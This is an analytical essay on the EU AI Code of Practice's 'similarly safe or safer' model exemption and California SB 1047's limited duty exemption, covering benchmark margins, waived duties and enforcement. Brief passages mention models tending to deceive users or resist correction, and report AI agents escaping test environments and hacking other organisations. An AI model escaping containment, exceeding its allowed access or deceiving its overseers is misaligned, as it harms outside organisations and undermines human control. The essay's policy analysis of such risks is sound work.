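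The required safety margin supports this reading. Signatories must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so uncertainty should count against the new model. This seems to conflict with the margin of error, which lets the new model score slightly higher than the reference model, while the safety margin seems to require a lower score. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one. They decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then require the data to rule out a difference of that size.

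Applied to AI models, the rule could be:

observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < largest acceptable difference

The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence on each benchmark. Suppose the developer sets the largest acceptable increase at 2 points. With 500 questions, the uncertainty is about 5.1 points, so the new model would have to score at least 3.1 points below the reference on every benchmark. With 20,000 questions, it could score up to about 1.2 points above the reference, and an equally capable model would pass all ten benchmarks about 93% of the time. Better tests would therefore make it easier for a safe model to qualify, giving developers a reason to improve their tests, which a regulator should want.

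The Code doesn't require this method, and Appendix 2 gives no figure for the safety margin. The third draft was more specific about margins in general. It asked signatories to give numerical margins where possible and to consider whether they had brought out the model's full abilities, how accurate similar assessments had been, and how much the model might improve after release. These factors would still be sensible to consider in a comparison.

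### The allowance for minor increases

A new model that scores higher than the margin allows can still qualify, because the Code lets signatories disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in the systemic risk. The third draft did not include this exception.

The allowance is useful when a model scores higher on a test for a harmless reason. A small model might beat the large one by four points on a cyber benchmark because it is better at formatting its answers or writing routine code, even though it is no better at finding vulnerabilities. Requiring a full assessment because of that difference would be wasteful.

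But the allowance makes the benchmark condition much less definite. Comparing scores is meant to avoid a second full risk assessment. Yet to decide whether a higher score matters, the developer has to know how that ability affects the risk, which is one of the things a full assessment is meant to establish. The same increase could also matter more at some levels than at others. Going from 20% to 24% might change nothing if an attack requires ten successful steps in a row, but a four-point gain could be serious in a model that is already close to completing the attack. The developer should therefore explain what the additional ability is, not just point out that the increase is small.

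### No known difference that raises the risk

The remaining condition covers differences that benchmarks miss. The developer must consider whether any known difference in the two models' architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially. For example, if the small model is easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards, it may fail this condition even if it scores lower on every benchmark.

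The test relies heavily on this condition to cover propensities, because the benchmark condition refers to increases in "capabilities" and most benchmarks measure ability. Propensities such as a tendency to deceive users or resist correction matter for the risk of losing control over a model.

Cost can also affect risk. A small model is usually cheaper and faster, and the Code lists scalability and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. Suppose a large model completes a hacking task in 60% of attempts and a small one in 20%, but the small one costs a tenth as much to run. An attacker could make ten attempts with the small model for the price of one with the large model, and if the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the small model could still be the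 better tool for an attacker who can easily check whether an attack has worked. Similarly, a cheap model with ten times as many users might manipulate more people, even if it is less persuasive in each conversation.

The word "known" is a weak point, because a developer that has never compared how often its two models deceive users doesn't know of any difference. The condition also covers "other reasonable grounds" for believing that the risk is higher, but these too require some evidence. The safety margin should help, since signatories have to allow for uncertainty when they assess this condition. But it is hard to see how any margin could make up for having no data on an important propensity, and it would be sensible to run the missing test.

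### Guidance from the AI Office

The AI Office could settle many of these questions without changing the Code, because signatories agree to interpret it in line with any guidance the Office gives on the AI Act. The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Office for ongoing guidance on compliance in the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The passages of the Commission's guidelines that METR quotes explain when a developer has a new model, and so when it might need a comparison. They don't quantify "negligible" or specify which benchmarks to use.

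The final version of Appendix 2 also omits the second draft's suggestion that developers ask the AI Office when in doubt. Developers can still ask, but they don't have to, even when the scores are close.

The most useful guidance would set the largest score difference that counts as negligible for each risk and require tests precise enough to detect a difference of that size. It could also have developers choose their benchmarks and tolerance before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer whose new model scores four points higher than the reference model could decide afterwards that five points is negligible.

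## Duties the EU status lifts, and how it is claimed and lost

A signatory whose new model passes the comparison can drop up to five duties. Samwald and colleagues set different terms for each. The signatory can drop two of them for one risk at a time, while the rest depend on the whole model or on all of the company's models. One duty concerns the Framework, the document in which a signatory describes how it assesses and manages systemic risk across its models.

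| Duty that falls away | Provision | What has to qualify | Limits of the original duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by independent outside evaluators, in addition to the developer's own tests | Appendix 3.5 | The model, for the risk in question | Also falls away if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Measure 3.5 | The model, for the risk in question | None |
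| Updating the Model Report every six months | Measure 7.6 | The model, for every systemic risk identified | Covers only a signatory's most capable models |
| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | Measure 10.2 | The model; the Code doesn't specify for which risks | Applies only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Publishing a summary of the Framework | Measure 10.2 | All of the signatory's models | Applies only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

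### What each exemption is worth

The exemption from outside testing probably saves the most work. Without it, a developer has to look for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and then give them adequate access, information and time. This applies to every full assessment, not just the one before release.

The duty to give access after release works differently, because the developer has less control over the results. The developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free use of the most capable version on the market, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. If a model has the status for cyber-attacks, none of these duties apply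 to that risk. Researchers studying it can still pay for ordinary access, but they can't insist on using the version with the fewest safeguards, and the promise not to retaliate doesn't cover them.

The exemption from six-monthly updates often makes no difference to small models, because the duty covers only a signatory's most capable models, and a small model with a larger sibling is rarely one of them. The duty also doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed since the last report or if a more capable one is due within a month. Where the duty does apply, the exemption saves much more work than writing a report, because Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment each time. A new flagship that is cheaper than its predecessor but no more capable might benefit most.

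This exemption also requires the model to qualify on every systemic risk the developer identified, including any beyond the four mandatory ones. A developer that identifies a fifth risk needs a fifth successful comparison, which slightly discourages developers from searching thoroughly for risks.

Measure 10.2 exempts any "similarly safe or safer model" from the requirement to publish a summary of the Model Report. A model can have that status for one risk and not for another, but the measure doesn't say which risks count. Read literally, it would exempt a model that qualified only on manipulation, even if that model posed a serious cyber risk. A developer could support this reading by pointing out that Measure 7.6 explicitly requires a model to qualify on every identified risk, which suggests that the drafters left the condition out of Measure 10.2 deliberately. But this reading would defeat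 the purpose of the summary, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. It is safer to assume that a model must qualify on every risk.

Few companies could use the exemption from publishing a summary of their Framework. A large reference model that has been through the full assessment doesn't itself have the "similarly safe or safer" status, so its developer must still publish the summary. The exemption might suit a company whose models all qualify by comparison with another company's model, but it would need deep knowledge of that model.

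### What the developer must still do

Everything else in the chapter continues to apply to a model with the status. For each model, the developer must still:

- identify the systemic risks and develop scenarios for how they could cause harm;
- run its own state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour;
- model each risk and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
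- decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and hold the model back if they aren't;
- put appropriate safeguards in place and protect the model from theft (a separate exemption covers the security of models weaker than an open-weight one);
- send the AI Office a Model Report, and update it if the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold;
- monitor the model after release, for example through user feedback and rewards for people who report flaws;
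- report serious incidents.

The deadlines for incident reports are short, and they are the same for a small model with the status as for a flagship model. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

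### How much separate work smaller models need

Every item on the list above applies to each of the three models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Campos expected developers to have very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku once they had shown that Opus was safe. That understates developers' duties, but it may be a fair forecast of their workload.

A developer can reuse a lot of work across models it trains together. A literature review on biological weapons or a forecast of computing costs isn't about any particular model, so the developer only has to do it once. It can adapt the same scenarios and run the same automated tests on all three models. The Code also allows a single Model Report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others, which should often be true of a comparison. But the developer would save most of this work even if the smaller models didn't qualify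 as "similarly safe or safer". That status mainly saves the work of dealing with outsiders.

The closing paragraph of the Code's Appendix 2.2 gives some support for a more generous reading, because it refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. All five items in the table are outright exemptions, so it is unclear what the "reduced" parts are. The word may be left over from the third draft, which let developers of derived models reuse the original model's evaluation results.

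If "reduced" has a meaning, it has to come from elsewhere in the Code. Measure 1.2 lets a developer avoid repeating parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments", but this refers to earlier assessments of the same model, so it doesn't clearly let a developer use the large model's assessment for the small one. The recital on proportionality has no such restriction and allows less detailed scrutiny where risks are lower. However, a recital normally guides how a commitment is read and doesn't remove it.

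METR reads the provision much as Campos does. Its template lets a developer simplify its reporting and run "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a qualifying model stays within established bounds. But in the Code, "lighter-touch" evaluations don't have to meet the quality standards that apply to the comparison, so they would probably not be enough. METR also warns that its template may not fully adhere to the Code.

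On the most defensible reading, which is narrower than either of these, a developer can go into less depth where the large model's assessment already answers a question, but still needs rigorous test results for the small model. The Model Report must compare the model's risks when its safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully brought out. It must also describe the limitations of those safeguards, and tests on the large model can't show how easily an attacker could get round the small model's safeguards.

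### The three models under the Code

Suppose the developer trains its medium model on extra programming data, and the medium model then beats the large one by several points on the cyber benchmarks. The developer investigates and finds that the medium model really is better at finding vulnerabilities. The medium model therefore fails the comparison for cyber-attacks but passes for the other three risks. The small model passes for all four. The developer has identified no other systemic risks.

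| | Large (reference) | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | All four risks | Cyber-attacks only | None |
| Free access after release | All four risks | Cyber-attacks only | None |
| Six-monthly updates | Yes | Only if it counts among the most capable | No |
| Public summary of the Model Report, where necessary | Yes | Yes, on the cautious reading | No |
| Own evaluations, acceptance decision and Model Report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
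| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer therefore needs five outside evaluations instead of twelve. It still has to publish a summary of its Framework where necessary, because the large model doesn't have the status.

The Code doesn't define "most capable", so it is unclear whether the medium model needs the updates. It is weaker than the large model overall but better at finding vulnerabilities. The updates are meant to keep track of systemic risk, so there is a good case for treating it as one of the developer's most capable models. The developer can't use the status to avoid the updates, because the medium model failed one comparison.

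### Claiming the status

A developer decides for itself that its model qualifies for the status and explains why in the Model Report, which it normally has to give the AI Office by the day of release. There is no application, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Measure 7.3 requires the report to justify how the reference meets the conditions of Appendix 2.1 and how the new model meets those of Appendix 2.2. Measure 7.4 requires a further justification if no independent outside evaluator helped test the model. The developer has to provide both justifications for the small model. An outside evaluator helped test the medium model, but only for cyber-attacks. Read literally, Measure 7.4 then requires no justification for the three risks that no outsider tested, although the Measure 7.3 justification should cover them.

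The Code doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, but the AI Office can check it against other parts of the report. These include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, a description of how the developer brought out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The report must also explain how the new model differs from the developer's other models on the market.

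If the reference model has been through the Code's assessment, the AI Office can compare the two Model Reports. If the reference model dates from before July 2025, there may be no report on it, and the Office would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to include about it. A careful developer would include the older model's test results and explain how it obtained them. Otherwise, the Office could not tell whether the two models faced equally demanding tests.

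The AI Office may also not learn why a model wasn't tested externally until three weeks after its release. If the developer releases the model with only an interim Model Report, that report doesn't have to include the justification required by Measure 7.3, and the full report can follow 15 business days later.

The developer must keep records of the key decisions in its risk assessment and provide them on request. These records could reveal more than the report does. For example, they might show that the developer ran twelve benchmarks and reported only the ten that the new model passed.

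### Losing the status

A model's status depends on its reference. If the reference loses its own status, the signatory has six months to find another reference that the model can match. If it finds none, it must treat the model as subject to the whole chapter and complete the work it had skipped or reduced.

Suppose a year after release, researchers find a better way to test models' knowledge of dangerous viruses, and the large model turns out to be much more capable than its developer thought. The developer can no longer defend its conclusion that the biological risk is acceptable, so the large model stops being a valid reference for that risk. Both smaller models relied on it, so unless the developer finds another reference, it has six months to arrange an outside evaluation of each and to give evaluators the access it had withheld. The small model no longer qualifies on every risk, so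 it may also need a public summary.

The developer could need more outside evaluations if the AI Office read Appendix 2.1 literally. Serious doubts about one risk would then disqualify the large model as a reference for all four risks, and the developer would need seven outside evaluations within six months, three for the medium model and four for the small one.

The Code doesn't make clear when the six months begin. The new test results might cast doubt on the large model in March, but the developer might not conclude until June that they disqualify it. If the period runs from the developer's conclusion, the smaller models could keep their exemptions until December instead of September. The AI Office could reasonably insist on the earlier date, since the conditions for a reference don't depend on when the developer accepts that they are no longer met.

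The six months are for the skipped work and don't allow the developer to keep selling a dangerous model. If the developer no longer considers the small model's risks acceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also update the Model Report within a reasonable time if the original reasons for release no longer hold. Under the Code's glossary, a reference model and the models compared with it are "similar models", so a serious incident involving the large model can be grounds for updating the reports on the other two.

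The developer gets no comparable grace period if the problem lies with the new model. If it wants to give the small model a web browser, and this materially changes what the model can do, it has to complete a full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. If the developer discovers a mistake in its original comparison, it was never entitled to the exemption, and the six-month rule doesn't apply because the reference model hasn't lost its status.

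A developer might also withdraw the small model before the six months are up and never do the missing work. That is sensible if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but less satisfactory if it is open-weight, since copies remain in use after the developer stops offering it.

### Losing the outside checks

All five exemptions make it harder for someone outside the company to test the model or follow what happens to it. Wrongly claiming the status therefore removes some of the checks that could have shown that the claim was wrong.

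A developer might test its small model with a poor set of hacking tools, find that it scores well below the large one, and conclude in good faith that it qualifies. An outside evaluator with better tools might find within days that the small model is better at hacking, but the Code doesn't require the developer to invite one, either before or after release.

The main reply to this objection is that the AI Office still receives the full Model Report. The developer can't remove anything from it except where national security law requires, and the public summary would have contained much less. An expert at the AI Office might notice that the small model had fewer attempts at each task, or that its sample outputs ended in software errors. The full report is therefore a safeguard against mistakes that leave traces in the developer's own results.

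It does much less for mistakes that leave no evidence. If nobody ran a test, the AI Office has no results to review. Its staff also may not have time to examine every claim closely. In the July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

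The objection is therefore strongest for close comparisons. If the small model is far weaker than the large one on every relevant test, outsiders are unlikely to overturn the result, and their time is better spent on the large model. The medium model is much more likely to be a borderline case, yet it gets the same exemptions for every risk on which it narrowly passes.

The evaluators who test the large model already have the tools and access they need, so the developer could have them repeat the comparison benchmarks on its sibling models. This would cost much less than a second full evaluation and would catch a developer that had tested its models unequally. The Code doesn't require this, but the developer could report the results as part of its justification.

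### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to check a claim itself instead of relying on the developer's report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. When the Commission orders access to a model for an evaluation, it can request the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can request more access than employees have, but every request must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission can also have the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, after considering their ties to the developer and other AI companies.

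If a comparison is disputed, the most useful step would be to run the same tests on the new model and its reference. Evaluators with access to the versions with the fewest safeguards could find out whether the new model scored lower because it knew less or because it refused more questions.

The Commission could start with a formal request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could ask for every benchmark result on both models, including those the developer left out of its report.

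The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules negligently as well as deliberately, so a developer that makes an honest but careless comparison could still be fined. Giving misleading answers to formal requests is a separate ground for a fine. A developer that repeated a false justification in such an answer would be easier to fine than one that had only put it in a Model Report.

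In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. It can reopen a closed case if the information it relied on was incomplete, incorrect or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

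The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, that period starts when the conduct ends. If a developer wrongly relied on the status from September 2026 until it retired the model in September 2027, and the Commission treated this as continuing conduct, the Commission would have until September 2032. A formal request for information restarts the period, up to a general limit of ten years.

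These powers enforce the Act, and the Code is only a way of showing compliance with it, so wrongly claiming the status isn't automatically an offence. But the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so a developer that skipped outside testing without qualifying for the exemption would have to show that it met the Act's requirements another way.

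### Enforcement so far

Claims from the Code's first year are unlikely to lead to fines by themselves. The European Commission promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. A developer that read the exemptions generously in that period would probably get a chance to correct the problem, but it has less excuse for relying on the same reading now.

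Most disagreements may never become public. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office discusses a developer's practices with the developer, a "first tool of choice", and intends to use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which the Commission lists as a way to promote consistent application of the Code. It could use the taskforce to settle what "reduced" means, or which risks a model must qualify on to avoid publication.

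In the first public test of its new powers, the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December, it was still assessing the replies and, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc cites, preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Neither account suggests that either case involves a claim that one model was as safe as another.

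The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. This may give OpenAI and Anthropic a defence, but it would be of little use in a dispute over a claim to "similarly safe or safer" status. A developer claims that status for a model it is putting on the market, so it could hardly argue that the claim was part of its research.

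The incidents could still affect comparisons. If a model that a developer uses as a reference escapes from a test environment and attacks another company, the developer has to ask whether the model's risks of cyber-attacks and loss of control are still acceptable. If they aren't, the model can no longer serve as a reference for those risks, and the six-month rule applies to every model that relied on it.

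## California's limited duty exemption and its removal

The exemption in California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than the EU status. It would have lifted nearly all of the bill's safety duties, and developers could have claimed it for models they had not yet trained.

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and models likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. No known model was that large in early 2024, so nobody knew whether such models would be dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes Senator Wiener as saying that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but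 showed "warning signs", and that only testing could rule out such capabilities in the next generation. The exemption was for large models that turned out to be harmless.

The bill set a high bar for harm. A capability was hazardous if it made one of these outcomes significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure;
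- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts retrained or modified the model to bring it out, so a developer could not rely on the model's refusals.

### The comparison before training

Before training began, a developer could exempt a model that it expected to score lower than a reference model on every relevant benchmark. The reference could be a model that was too small for the bill to cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model that already had the exemption. By mid-April the bill also required that the new model be no more generally capable than the reference.

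The relevant benchmarks were those in the definition of a covered model, which measured a model's overall capability. They would presumably have included tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The exemption did not require a test of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, whereas the EU Code calls for benchmarks relevant to each risk.

This matters most for specialised models. A company might train a very large model almost entirely on genetic sequences. The model would do badly on general tests, probably worse than an ordinary chatbot, yet it might be able to help design a dangerous virus. Read literally, the comparison would have let the company exempt it. The added condition on general capability would not have prevented this, because the model would have had little general capability. Only a different rule, under which an exemption was unreasonable if the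 developer ignored foreseeable risks, could have blocked the exemption.

The developer also had to predict the result of the comparison before the model existed. According to Wiener's statement, this is difficult because a model's average performance can be predicted from the computing power used to train it, but its performance on any individual task is harder to predict. The exemption required a lower score than the reference model's on every benchmark, with no margin of error, so a developer could confidently predict that a model would qualify only if it was much weaker than its reference. The developer did not have to check the prediction once the model existed.

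Few developers could have used a small model as the reference. A covered model was by definition very large or very capable, so it would normally outscore any model below the threshold unless its developer had trained it inefficiently or on narrow data. The bill also did not define what it meant to "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of a later version of the bill, called it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause the kind of harm the bill targeted. If no one could give a stronger assurance than that, it is doubtful that GPT-4 manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.

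The other kind of reference, a model that was already exempt, would have been more useful, but only after someone had exempted a first model. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would probably be unable to determine before training that a model qualified for the exemption. A company building the world's most capable model would have had no stronger model to compare it with.

### Testing after training

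Such a company could still train its model with all of the bill's safeguards in place and try for the exemption afterwards. It then had to test the model for hazardous capabilities, following a safety and security protocol it had written before training.

The protocol had to name the tests and the results that would be good enough. It had to explain how the tests allowed for a margin of safety and for later modifications, such as giving the model new tools. It also had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added that the tests must address whether someone could use the model to build a more dangerous one.

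This was much better evidence than a forecast because the developer had a finished model to examine and had to look for the dangerous abilities themselves. The developer also had to commit to the tests in advance, which the EU Code's benchmark comparison doesn't require.

A developer that passed its own tests would have had to send its methods and results to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, within 90 days and no more than 30 days after releasing the model. The public could therefore have been using a model for a month before any official could read how its developer had tested it.

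The two routes could be used in sequence, because a model exempted after testing could serve as the reference for later models. If one company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, kept every safeguard in place, tested it thoroughly and found no hazardous capabilities, that model would become exempt. A second company planning a weaker model could then point to the first one and claim the exemption before training, without a shutdown capability, a protocol or any dangerous-capability tests of its own. The second model would also be exempt, so a third company could compare its model with that one.

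This would have kept most of the cost with the few companies at the frontier, which seems fair, since theirs were the models nobody understood yet. But the second company did not need access to the first company's model or test results. It might not have known that the first model was exempt, because the bill did not require the Frontier Model Division to publish a list of exempt models.

### What the exemption lifted

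An exempt model escaped the main duties both before training and before release. The table follows the April text.

| Duty | Covered model without the exemption | Exempt model |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft and misuse | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control | Yes | No |
| Write a safety and security protocol, send it to the state and review it every year | Yes | No |
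| Test for hazardous capabilities after training | Yes | No, if exempt before training |
| Put safeguards in place before release | Yes | No |
| Hold back training or release while an unreasonable risk of severe harm remains | Yes | No |
| Certify compliance every year | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes, but not theft of the model or a failure of its controls |
| Publish a uniform price list, if the developer sells access | Yes | Yes |

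The limited duty exemption differed most sharply from the EU Code by removing the duty to hold back a dangerous model, a duty that signatories to the Code keep. Under SB 1047, a developer that found its model lacked hazardous capabilities did not also have to decide whether the model's risks were acceptable.

The spring amendments narrowed the duty to report incidents. In February, a developer had to report the theft of any covered model. By April, theft no longer counted as an incident if the model was exempt. That makes sense if the model is harmless, since a thief gains nothing dangerous. But if the developer had exempted a dangerous model by mistake, the state might not have learned of its theft.

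### Perjury and honest mistakes

Developers could exempt their own models without the Frontier Model Division's approval, but they had to send it a certification, under penalty of perjury, that gave the basis for the claim. At first, the Division only had to review annual compliance reports, which developers of exempt models did not file. In June, the wording changed from reviewing "annual certification reports" to annually reviewing all certification reports, which appears to have extended the Division's review to exemptions.

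The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, worried about how much it relied on self-assessment. It told the Senate committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for independent audits. It was writing about the safety protocols, but the objection applies more strongly to an exemption that let a developer go without a protocol.

The perjury clause caused a good deal of alarm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings explains that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to have wilfully stated something they knew to be false, so a wrong forecast made in good faith would not qualify.

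For the same reason, the perjury clause would have done little to improve weak claims. It could have deterred a developer from hiding a bad test result, but not from being too optimistic, because a prosecutor would have found it very hard to prove that a company knew its unfinished model would score higher than it predicted.

By its March version, the bill had a rule for honest mistakes. A developer that exempted a model in error still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the ordinary duties.

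The rule was generous, but its 30-day limit was odd. A developer that had claimed the exemption before training did not have to test the finished model, so no required test could reveal the error in time. Careful companies would have run the benchmarks anyway, but others might have learned of the error months later from a user or an outside researcher, when the rule no longer protected them.

After that, a developer that had relied on an unreasonable exemption still had all of its original duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. "Foreseeable" meant that another developer of a comparable model, a government standards body, or a testing organisation cited by such a body had already identified the problem by the time of release.

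This definition did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company might have been responsible for missing something that only a rival knew. But a danger that nobody had yet identified could not make an exemption unreasonable. The bill had no equivalent of the EU Code's six-month period for catching up, and no clause that clearly ended an exemption when new evidence appeared. A court might have held that a developer lost the exemption once it could no longer vouch for the model, but the developer could have replied that it had made a reasonable determination and that the bill required nothing more.

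The state's Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. From June, the percentages applied only to the cost of computing power. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could also order a developer to delete a model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat.

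### How the wording changed

The exemption appeared in seven published versions of the bill within four months. Three of them contain the most important changes.

| | 7 February | 16 April | 5 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | Limited duty exemption |
| Before training, the developer | must determine whether it can make the claim | may do so | may do so |
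| Standard of proof | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Same | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none |
| General capability | Not mentioned separately | No greater than the reference | Equal to or less than the reference |
| Source of the benchmarks | Definition of a covered model | Definition of a covered model | State guidance, due by July 2026 |
| Rule on honest mistakes | None | Yes | Yes |

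The new name was more accurate. "Positive safety determination" suggested that someone had established that the model was safe, when the developer might only have predicted that it would be weak. "Limited duty exemption" describes the legal effect without suggesting that the model is safe.

The change from "shall" to "may" answered a complaint from industry. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". It led a coalition arguing that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to show that a model was safe before training it, but could not show this without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that this misread the text, which only required a developer to determine whether it could make the claim. A developer that could not make the claim could still train the model with safeguards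 in place. The April version removed the duty to make this determination.

The coalition's arguments about vagueness were stronger. A developer claiming the exemption had to incorporate all relevant guidance, including "industry best practices", when the industry had agreed on hardly any. It was also unclear who would decide which benchmarks counted as commonly used, a serious gap in the comparison that the Senate committee itself raised.

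The June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped benchmarks from the definition of covered models and used only computing power and a training cost of more than $100 million. The Frontier Model Division was to issue guidance on the thresholds and benchmarks for the exemption by 1 July 2026. Until then, developers would still have had to decide for themselves how to show that one model was no more capable than another.

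The June amendments also lowered the standard of proof, a change that MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* singles out in its summary. Under the old standard, a developer had to exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A company whose biology tests had all come back negative might still have hesitated, because a more skilled tester could always find something new. The new standard required reasonable assurance, which, the bill added, "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This was a sensible change, because negative tests can make a dangerous ability unlikely but cannot exclude it.

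A less noticeable amendment changed the definition of a hazardous capability. The original test was whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. From June, the test considered only access to covered models that were not exempt. If an exempt model could already give an attacker the same help, the new model's help no longer counted. The drafters probably wanted to protect developers whose models offered only what any harmless large model could offer. But the amendment made the definitions circular, because a model was exempt if it lacked hazardous capabilities, and a capability was hazardous only if exempt models did not already provide it.

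### Why an Assembly committee removed it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June 2024 and proposed removing the exemption. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the next amended version under 20 June.

In its analysis, the committee first objected that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". It quoted CalChamber's catch-22 argument, which CalChamber had repeated almost word for word even though claiming the exemption was now optional. This was a fair criticism of the comparison before training, but it did not apply to the exemption that a developer could earn by testing a finished model. The quotation was also a strange choice, because CalChamber was complaining that developers could not get the exemption, and the committee removed it altogether.

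The other reason for removing the exemption was one of principle. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill assumed that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them. Wiener had instead described the threshold as the point at which developers should start testing, because nobody knew what they would find. On his account, it makes sense to exempt a model that has passed the tests.

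The committee's analysis supports Wiener's view. It says that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that in five years it might be pointless to test them rigorously. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold from 2027. This would have exempted whole classes of models at once, based on evidence the state had reviewed rather than each developer's word. But it would have been slower, and would not have helped a company with one harmless model above the threshold.

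The committee's version required every developer of a covered model to have cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause severe harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer also had to certify compliance every year and, from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. *SB 1047*, the text that reached the governor in September, would also have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

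### Whether removal made the bill better

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that removing the exemption raised the cost of compliance without improving safety. The argument is strongest when a developer has already shown, through good tests, that a model cannot help with any of the listed harms. An annual certificate and an outside audit then add expense but prevent very little. Because the bill required only reasonable safeguards, the developer could still have argued that such a model needed hardly any, but it would have had to do the paperwork.

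Companies behind the frontier would have lost the most from the exemption's removal. The exemption would have let a company start training a model clearly weaker than an exempt one without a protocol or a shutdown capability. After the removal, that company would have had the same duties before training as the developer of the world's most powerful model.

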